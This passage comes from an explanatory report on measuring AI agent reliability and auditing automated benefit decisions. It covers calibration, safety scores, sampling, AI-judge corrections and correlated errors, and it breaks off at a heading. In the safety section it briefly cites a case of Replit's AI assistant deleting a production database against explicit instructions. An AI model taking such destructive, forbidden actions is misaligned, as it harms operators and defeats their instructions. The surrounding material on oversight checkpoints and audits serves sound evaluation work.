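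This may be partly because the failures were mild. The team injected faults into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. If the tests ran that way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) returned a failure to the agent. A claims database that goes down for an hour would be a much harder test.

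Robustness is a ratio, so it can also be high when an agent's baseline accuracy is low. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an overall robustness of 0.92.

### Predictability and calibration

Calibration compares the confidence that an agent states with how often it succeeds. The team asks for a score from 0 to 100 after each task and groups the tasks into bins by that score. Then:

calibration = 1 − sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin × gap between success rate and average confidence)

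Suppose the agency's agent assigns 95% confidence to 3,000 of its 4,000 tasks and completes 2,760 of them, or 92%. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 1,000 and completes 840, or 84%. The gaps between confidence and completion rate are 3 and 24 percentage points, so its calibration is 1 − (0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.24), or about 0.92.

An agent that stated 90% confidence on every task would be perfectly calibrated, but staff could not use its confidence to find the 400 failures. Finding them requires discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives about 0.5. Across the 15 agents, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, but discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. On τ-bench, most agents' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. An operator that plans to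 pass low-confidence tasks to a caseworker should therefore ask for the discrimination figure first.

For the overall score, the team uses the Brier score instead of either measure. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). It rewards calibration and discrimination together, but also accuracy. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.81, but would have scored 0.84 if it had stated 80% confidence every time.

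### Safety, and why it stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks the rules while doing a legitimate task and how much harm that does. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks that do contain one, where the worst violation in a task counts as 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The two combine as:

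safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Suppose the agency's agent breaks a rule in 80 of its 4,000 tasks: 60 at low severity, 16 at medium and four at high. Compliance is 0.98. The average severity is (60 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) ÷ 80, or about 0.34, so the harm score is 0.66. The safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.34, or 0.993.

The team leaves the safety score out of the overall average because the worst harms are rare. If an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%, good consistency could offset those catastrophes in the average. The team would instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

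That argument is sound, but it also counts against the safety score, which is itself an average. The agent would score the same 0.993 with 27 severe violations and no others, or with 108 minor ones. One agent on the tracker has a safety score that rounds to 1.00, although about 1% of its tasks contained a violation. An operator should therefore report the number of severe violations separately and describe each one. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. An overseer would have needed to hear about the deletion itself.

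### The overall score

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across agents, it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The most accurate agent has a reliability score of 0.85, slightly below the top score of 0.87, which an agent with 74.6% accuracy achieved.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose rapidly. This seems right for the GAIA benchmark, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The size of the gap between the gains in reliability and accuracy is harder to judge because the two scales differ. Every agent already scores at least 0.84 on robustness, so this third of the reliability score has little room to rise.

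Another objection is that enough accuracy would make these measures redundant, because an agent that never fails is consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle in their post, but they put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.9%, the agency's agent would still fail on four refusals a month.

### Recoverability and governability

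Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. One is recoverability, the operator's ability to detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Suppose the agency notices 320 of the agent's 400 failures and reverses 280 of them before the claimant suffers any loss. It could report a recovery rate of 88% for the failures it noticed, but the rate for all failures is 70%. To estimate the 70% figure, the agency has to look for failures among tasks that seemed to go well.

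Governability is the operator's ability to audit the agent's decisions and constrain them over time. It includes tracing where stored information came from and deleting it when the law requires. No single percentage measures governability, but an inspectorate can test it. The inspectorate could pick 50 finished tasks and ask staff to reconstruct from the log what the agent did and which permission covered each action. It could also have the agency withdraw a permission and check that the agent can no longer use it.

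Pan and colleagues want every action with an outside effect to pass a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot disable. The checkpoint also gives operators a useful measure, the share of unsafe actions it blocks before they take effect.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

How capable an agent appears depends heavily on the success rate the operator requires. METR times human experts on software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the experts needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

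The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the task length by a factor of almost eleven. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the results were generally within the earlier confidence intervals, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact minutes.

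A benefits agency would probably demand a success rate above 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance, and that no data exist at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, but an operator also needs to know how long they are now.

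### What live logs can supply

An operator can compute some of these measures from its ordinary records, while others require it to run tasks again or create special conditions.

| Measure | Source |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Live logs, plus reviewers' judgement of the outcome |
| Calibration and discrimination | Live logs with a confidence score for each task, plus reviewers' judgement |
| Violations, blocked actions and reversals | Live logs, plus a search for violations that nobody noticed |
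| Five-run success, consistency of outcome and actions | Repeated runs on a copy of the records |
| Robustness to faults, new formats and rewording | Staged runs |
| Response to rare, dangerous situations | Staged runs |

Measuring consistency requires a copy of the records, because the agent stops the payment and sends the letter the first time it runs a live task. The agency could copy 200 past refusals into a test environment and run each five times. Any similar refusals in its live log that ended differently are also worth reviewing, but differences between the claims may justify the different outcomes.

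Real outages give some evidence about the agent's robustness. The agency can compare the agent's success rate during an outage with its usual rate, but the tasks may not be comparable if, say, outages tend to happen at night when the agent processes the backlog.

These measures only work if the log records much more than the final result. Pan and colleagues propose linking each task to the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions checked, any human intervention, and the effects and recovery. They also note that test evidence may stop being valid when the model, a prompt or a tool changes. If the provider updates the agent mid-month, the agency has to repeat the affected tests before quoting the old scores for the new version.

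### Benchmark tasks and live work

Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Tasks at work often depend on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR makes the same point about its own tasks and reports that agents did worse on messier ones.

AI may reliably complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company figures to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. He gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's benchmark. These figures concern different models, and METR measures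 task length by how long people new to a project take. By one estimate Naam mentions, they can take up to ten times as long as a specialist. Dividing four hours by ten gives 24 minutes, still longer than either company's figure.

Benchmarks can also have flaws of their own, such as exposed answers and wrong answer keys. A Princeton team found that its agents could get GAIA's answers from a file stored beside the task or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and it blocked both. Wrong answer keys distort measured calibration, because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the team dropped the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved markedly.

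In their post, Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to build tests from their own data. Using copied refusals as tests would resolve much of the objection for the agency. But these tests would not include a claimant who phones halfway through with new information, so the agency would also need live results.

### An AI judge for violations

In the Princeton study, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reads the record of each run and judges whether the agent broke a rule and how badly. The study lists this as a limitation, but it affects only the safety scores, since database checks and exact answers determine whether a task succeeded.

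The judge's instructions list exposure of personal data as "high" severity, at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but the team converts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 to "medium", which carries half the weight of a severe violation. A benefits agency that holds medical and bank details might well set that weight higher.

An AI judge with a modest error rate can badly distort a count of rare events. Suppose the agency's agent breaks a rule in 80 of 4,000 tasks, and the judge misses 20% of those violations and wrongly flags 2% of the clean tasks. It catches 64 real violations and adds 78 false ones, so the agency reports a violation rate of 3.6% instead of 2%. The judge could also undercount violations if it shares the agent's blind spots. Caseworkers therefore have to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged tasks, since the 16 missed violations are among the unflagged ones.

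## Sampled audits

The benefits agency in the invented example can't re-decide all 100,000 claims each month. In a sampled audit, it re-decides 400 of them and uses the results to estimate the error rate for the whole month, with a stated margin of uncertainty. The quality of the estimate depends on how the agency chooses the claims and how accurate its reviewers are.

### The audit step by step

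The agency starts with a complete list of the month's decisions. It should check the case log against records that the AI system does not produce, such as bank payments and posted letters, because a claim missing from the list cannot be selected. After the month closes, a computer draws 400 claims at random. If the agency records the seed (the number that starts the random draw), the inspectorate can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped a claim.

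Some files will be missing. Suppose staff can't find ten of the 400 sampled files, and 12 of the decisions in the other 390 were wrong. The agency shouldn't replace the ten with files that are easier to find, because files may go missing for the same reasons that decisions go wrong. It can report that the sample's error rate is 3.0% if all ten missing decisions were right and 5.5% if all ten were wrong.

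Reviewers should see what the claimant submitted but not what the system decided, because seeing a decision tends to bias people towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, acknowledges this weakness in its human labels, since the labelling form showed an AI judge's verdict. Hiding the decision isn't always possible, because a refused claimant's file may contain a letter complaining about the refusal. The agency can remove everything dated after the decision and report how many files still revealed it.

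Two caseworkers then judge each claim separately. If they disagree, a senior caseworker settles the claim, also without seeing the system's answer. In the rest of this example, staff find all 400 files and count 12 errors.

### The Wilson interval and the sample size

The estimate is 12 ÷ 400, or 3%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, contains every true error rate that would put the observed 3% within 1.96 standard errors of it. For n claims with a share p of errors, its two ends are:

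[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 1,700 to 5,200 errors in the month. A simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.3% to 4.7%, but it is unreliable when errors are few. If the reviewers found no errors, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying certainty that the system makes no errors, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 1%.

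Halving the interval takes roughly four times as many claims. With 48 errors in 1,600 claims, the interval runs from 2.3% to 4.0%. Halving it again takes 6,400 claims and gives 2.6% to 3.4%. If two caseworkers each spend half an hour on a claim, the three audits take 400, 1,600 and 6,400 hours.

The size of the month's caseload hardly affects the interval. A random sample of 400 from ten million claims would give practically the same one, so a large operator doesn't need to review a fixed percentage of its cases. Reviewing only a handful is too few even for a small operator. This assumes that the agency draws claims individually rather than in batches from a few offices.

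### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

A simple random sample of 400 claims contains only about 16 refusals, of which about four are wrong. If 12 of the 16 are right, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 50% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use to the inspectorate.

In a stratified sample, the agency divides the claims into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose it reviews 200 refusals and 200 approvals:

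| Stratum | Claims | Reviewed | Errors found | Claims each review represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 4,000 | 200 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 96,000 | 200 | 4 | 480 | 1,920 |
| Total | 100,000 | 400 | 54 | | 2,920 |

The agency needs the weights in the fifth column because it reviewed a far larger share of refusals than of approvals. The estimated error rate is 2.9% with the weights, but the agency would report 13.5% (54 errors in 400 claims) without them.

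The interval for precision shrinks to between 69% and 80%. But the interval for the overall error rate becomes about 15% wider than with a simple random sample, because each wrong approval that reviewers find adds 480 errors to the estimated total. An inspectorate should accept the wider interval only if it cares more about wrong refusals than about a precise overall error rate.

Risk-weighted sampling gives claims a higher chance of selection if they seem more likely to be wrong. The agency counts each error it finds as one divided by that claim's chance of selection. An error with a 1-in-500 chance of selection therefore counts as 500 errors when it is found, but it is found in only one audit in 500 on average, so it adds an average of one error per audit. This keeps the weighted total unbiased even if the risk scores are poor, although poor scores make it less precise.

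The gain in precision can be modest. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive with incomplete papers and contain half of the month's 3,000 errors. The best split for estimating the overall error rate assigns 95 of the 400 reviews to those claims, compared with about 40 in a simple random sample. This is as precise as a simple random sample of about 510 claims.

Both designs require the agency to give every claim a nonzero chance of selection and to record that chance before the review. The agency should also avoid very small chances, since a single error found in a claim with a 1-in-10,000 chance of selection would add 10,000 errors to the estimate.

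### Audits of low-confidence and appealed cases

Auditing only the claims on which a system is least confident does not establish its overall error rate, though an agency short of reviewers will be tempted to do it. Suppose a system makes 100,000 claims, and the 10,000 least confident contain 2,000 errors. A random audit of those 10,000 would correctly find that 20% are wrong, but it would not measure errors in the other 90,000. If none of those were wrong, the overall error rate would be 2%, and if all of them were, it would be 92%. The upper figure is implausible, but the reason for doubting it would have to come from outside the audit.

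The usual reason is trust in the system's confidence scores, but in the Princeton airline tests, most agents' scores were no better than chance. Errors made with high confidence may also be the most troubling, because caseworkers are unlikely to look at them.

Appeals have the same flaw, because people paid by mistake don't file them. To estimate the error rate, the agency can treat low-confidence and appealed claims as strata, draw a random sample from the remaining claims, and weight the results.

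### Rare errors

Some errors are so harmful that the agency needs to know they almost never happen. Suppose the inspectorate worries about the system cutting off a terminally ill claimant. If a fraction r of cases contain this error and cases are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if reviewers find no such errors in n cases, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

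For 400 clean claims, the upper bound is 0.75%, or 750 of these errors a month. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need 30,000 clean claims. If they found one error, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 10,000. The agency would then have to extend the sample to about 47,000 claims, with no further errors, to bring the bound back to one in 10,000.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. It used US rates from 2013 to calculate how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it matched or beat human drivers. All figures in the table are for 95% confidence, and the last column also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

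| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without failure to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't show that the cars were safe before they went on sale. They recommended pilot studies, other kinds of testing, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

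*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula for zero failures. The two larger figures for deaths each assume close to 100 deaths, well above the 30 that Kalra and Paddock set as the minimum for the approximation. The RAND figures are therefore sound, at least as orders of magnitude.

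### What driverless cars have shown since

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost exactly the distance in the table's first cell. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and notes that this is still too few to isolate fatal crashes. The zero-failure formula also no longer applies, because a Waymo car has been involved in a fatal crash. *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. Nothing in the account suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of blame. Even if this were the only death in those miles, the upper bound would be 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09.

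The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 55, which implies about three such crashes where the human benchmark predicted 58. Three is a small number, but chance alone could hardly explain the gap. If the benchmark is right, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

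These results came sooner than the RAND table might suggest because the improvement was much larger than 20%, and Kalra and Paddock's formulas imply that larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

The benchmark is now a bigger source of doubt than the mileage. According to Clubic, Waymo applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes because drivers don't report all of them. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Another criticism, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones, so the result may mostly reflect automatic braking. An insurance study described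 in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) largely answers this criticism. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than recent cars with driver assistance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by US insurers, has made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the results as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to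 monitor a large expansion.

The main difference between Waymo and the benefits agency is that crashes are visible. US rules require Waymo to report them, so every mile it drives adds to the evidence. A wrongly approved claim looks like any other until someone reviews it, so the n in 3/n is the number of claims reviewed, not the number decided. When errors leave a trace, the agency can search for them. For example, it could search all 100,000 claims for refusals of people with a terminal diagnosis on file and review each one.

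### When reviewers disagree

Agreement between reviewers looks better than it is when one answer is rare. Suppose each of the agency's two caseworkers finds 20 of the 400 sampled claims ineligible, but only 14 of those claims are the same. They also agree that 374 claims are eligible, so they agree on 388 claims, or 97%. Two people who each picked 20 claims at random would agree on 90.5% on average.

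Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.97 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa depends on how rare ineligible claims are, so the agency should also publish the counts. In this case, at least one caseworker considered 26 claims ineligible, and both did so for barely half of them.

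The caseworkers disagree on 12 claims, which is also the number of errors the audit found. If they agreed on seven of those errors, different rulings by the senior caseworker on the disputed claims could have put the total anywhere from 7 to 19, or 1.75% to 4.75%. That range is almost as wide as the sampling interval, and reviewing more claims wouldn't narrow it.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right, because two caseworkers who learned from the same faulty manual will give the same wrong answers.

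### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If reviewers' error rates are known, the agency can correct for them. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of the system's real errors that the reviewer marks as errors. Specificity is the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer marks as correct. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true error rate = (measured error rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

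In the earlier example, caseworkers who got one decision in a hundred wrong measured an error rate of 3.94%. The correction gives (0.0394 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.98 = 0.03, the true rate of 3%.

The reviewers' error rates are hard to measure. The agency could slip in claims that a panel of senior experts has already decided. But even if a reviewer made no mistakes on 300 correct decisions, the 3/n rule would only show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. A 1% rate would add about four false alarms to the 12 real errors in a sample of 400. Having two reviewers check each claim is a cheaper way to reduce false alarms. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly flag the same correct decision only once in 10,000 correct decisions, although shared training makes this more likely.

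### AI judges

Unlike the caseworkers, an AI judge could review all 100,000 claims. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, it would catch 2,400 of the 3,000 errors but also flag 4,850 correct decisions. The raw error rate based on its flags would be 7.25%, more than twice the true rate of 3%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges. People label a smaller set of cases that the judge has also marked, and comparing the two sets of answers gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In the agency's example, the corrected rate is (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75, or 3%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity estimate. If that estimate were 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 4.3%, and at 92% it would be −1%.

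*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measured its judge's specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The judge's error rate ranged from 2.3% on one dataset to 21.8% on another, so a single correction for all the datasets would have been wrong.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses another method, which has roots in survey sampling. It starts with the share of all cases the judge flags as errors, then subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeds the human rate on a labelled sample. If the judge flags 29 of the 400 audited claims and people find 12 errors, the excess is 17 ÷ 400, or 4.25 percentage points. Subtracting that from the judge's overall rate of 7.25% gives 3%. The method needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. It remains valid with a poor judge,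 but the interval will be wide.

A later version, PPI++, starts from the human result and adjusts it only as far as the judge deserves:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate in the sample)

The agency chooses λ to make the interval as narrow as possible. For this judge, the best λ is about 0.32. Suppose the judge had flagged 33 of the 400 sampled claims (8.25%) but only 7.25% of all claims. The sample probably contained a slightly higher share of errors than the full set, so PPI++ would lower the estimate from 3% to about 2.7%. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the one from human review alone.

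The next table compares the methods for the agency's 400 human reviews. The weaker judge is the one described above, and the stronger has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. The last two columns show the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, around an estimate of 3%. Every method also assumes the human answers are right.

| Method | Further assumption | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
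|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | Random sample of the cases | ±1.67 | ±1.67 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Same sensitivity and specificity on labelled and live cases | ±2.95 | ±0.95 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Labelled cases are a random sample of the live ones | ±2.25 | ±0.87 |
| PPI++ | As above | ±1.45 | ±0.83 |

With the weaker judge, the agency would do better to ignore the 100,000 AI judgements than to apply either of the first two corrections. With the stronger judge, PPI++ makes 400 human reviews as informative as about 1,600.

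Lee and colleagues found the same limit on real data. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the seven judges did after correction. On an easier benchmark, even a small model gave a more precise corrected estimate than human labels alone. The judge must be very accurate when errors are rare. At a 3% error rate, their condition implies that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong decisions must be correct about 97.3% of the time before the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

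### Choosing between the corrections

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. The proof assumes that the human-labelled cases are a random sample of all the cases. Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen because operators often reuse an old labelled set with a different share of errors. Prediction-powered inference is then biased, but Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased as long as the judge's error rates on right and wrong decisions haven't changed.

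*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes calibrating a judge's scores against human labels. This method gave intervals nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen. But when correct answers made up 30% or 70% of the labelled set instead of the natural 51%, the method's estimates were off by 14 percentage points, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

The benefits agency can draw a fresh random sample every month, so PPI++ suits it better. The agency must not use the same 400 claims to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on those claims than on the rest.

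Rogan-Gladen's assumption can fail too, and some operators won't be able to test it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by hand, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (its specificity), and the study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both comments came from human reviewers, and the study calls the transfer of the rates to those pairs "plausible but untested".

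*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such a transfer can make an estimate worse. It compares two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one AI judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at marking the first model's answers than the second's. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put the first model ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval still excluded the true figure.

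The agency faces the same risk whenever the provider updates its system. Suppose the new version writes more elaborate reasons for its decisions, and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 93%. If the true error rate stays at 3% and the agency corrects the judge's results using the old specificity, it will report 5.6% and may withdraw an update that did no harm. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor or its quality differs between versions. The agency would therefore need new human reviews after each update, covering enough correct decisions to measure specificity well.

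## Errors that are correlated across cases

The benefits agency can use a monthly audit to estimate how many claims its system got wrong last month. That number could jump further next month if errors happen thousands at once than if they happen one at a time.

### Why one system can fail in bulk

Suppose 200 caseworkers decided the agency's 100,000 monthly claims, 500 each. One might misunderstand the rule on savings and another might rush on Fridays, but neither could get more than 500 claims a month wrong. Also, when one caseworker had a bad month, another would often have a good one.

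An AI system processes every claim with the same parts. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are identical for every claim, so a mistaken association in them can affect every claimant who fits the pattern. One badly worded line in the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each claim, can change thousands of decisions. If the system looks up wages in a data feed that is a month out of date, it may misjudge everyone who has just lost a job. A software release can replace the old version for all claims on the same day. Routing, which assigns each claim to a server, can also concentrate errors, because a misconfigured server may mishandle everything it receives.

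Caseworkers aren't fully independent either. They work from one manual, and a mistake in it reaches all 200 of them. But they don't all read it the same way, and one of them may notice that the mistaken instruction makes no sense.

### The correlation between two claims

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly errors go together within a cluster, a group of cases that share something, such as a form, an office or a month. For two claims in the same cluster, with an error rate of p:

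ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

ρ is 0 if errors are independent, in which case both claims are wrong with probability p², and 1 if the claims in a cluster are always either all correct or all wrong. With p at 3% and ρ at 0.01, the probability that both claims are wrong is about 0.0012 instead of 0.0009. Once the agency knows that one claim is wrong, the chance that another in the same cluster is wrong rises from 3% to about 4%.

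For two claims that hardly matters, but 100,000 claims form about five billion pairs.

### What a small correlation does to the monthly count

The standard deviation of the number of errors in n claims is:

√(n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

If errors are independent, the agency's monthly error count averages 3,000 with a standard deviation of about 54, so it falls between about 2,900 and 3,100 in 19 months out of 20. If the errors on every pair of claims in a month have a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the average is still 3,000, but the standard deviation is about 1,700.

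The 200 caseworkers would produce a much steadier total even if each of them were less consistent. Suppose ρ is 0.05 for two claims decided by the same caseworker and zero for claims decided by different ones. The standard deviation is then about 275, because the low error counts of good caseworkers largely offset the high counts of bad ones.

To find out how bad a bad month could be, the agency needs the whole distribution. A normal curve won't do, since with this average and standard deviation it gives a 4% chance of fewer than zero errors. The usual choice is the beta-binomial distribution, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends as the principled model for correlated test results. It works in two steps. Each month draws its own error rate from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%, and the month's claims then fail independently at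 that rate. Two parameters fix the curve:

α = p(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ

For the agency, α is 2.97 and β is 96.03. The monthly error count exceeds about 6,240 in one month in twenty and 4,000 in about one in four. It stays below about 2,700 in half of all months, so most months have fewer errors than the average.

The beta-binomial assumes a particular shape for the distribution. Suppose instead that a shared fault strikes in one month in fifty, and that the system makes about 14,900 errors in those months and about 2,760 in ordinary ones. The average is still 3,000 and ρ is still 0.01, but the bad months are quite different from those the beta-binomial predicts.

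| Model of the errors | Standard deviation | Exceeded one month in 20 | Exceeded one month in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54 | 3,090 | 3,130 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.01 | 1,700 | 6,240 | 8,260 |
| Rare shared fault, ρ = 0.01 | 1,700 | 2,850 | 14,900 |

If the rare-fault model is right, a forecast for a one-in-twenty bad month looks reassuring because it leaves out the fault, which occurs less often than that. An operator that publishes a bad-month forecast should therefore state which model of errors it used.

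### Last month's rate, from a random sample

A simple random sample of last month's claims still gives a sound estimate of that month's error rate when errors are correlated, because every decision is already right or wrong by the time the agency draws its 400 claims. If a faulty form had pushed the month's total to 6,240 errors, the sample would contain about 25 of them on average. The ordinary confidence interval remains valid for that month, so the agency shouldn't widen it merely because the errors came in clusters.

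### Samples drawn in batches

Correlation does matter if the agency draws its sample in clusters, say by fetching ten files from each of 40 offices.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who gave this approximation in 1965:

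design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here, m is the number of claims in each batch, or the average number if batches differ in size, and ρ is the correlation within a batch. The effective sample size is the number of claims divided by the design effect. With ρ = 0.2, the agency's 40 batches of ten have a design effect of 2.8, so its 400 claims are worth about 143 independent ones. If reviewers find 12 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 7.3%, instead of 1.7% to 5.2%. (Putting the effective sample size into the usual formula is itself a shortcut, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out.)

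Reviewing more files per office adds less and less information, because a batch can never provide more than 1/ρ independent claims would, which is five in this case. The same limit applies to asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so the ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

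A correlation near zero can still matter in a large cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of language models on a test with about 859 questions per subject, treating each subject as a cluster. The median within-subject correlation (ρ) of the difference between two models was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair, whose difference came mostly from certain subjects, the design effect was 31.5.

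### Clustered standard errors

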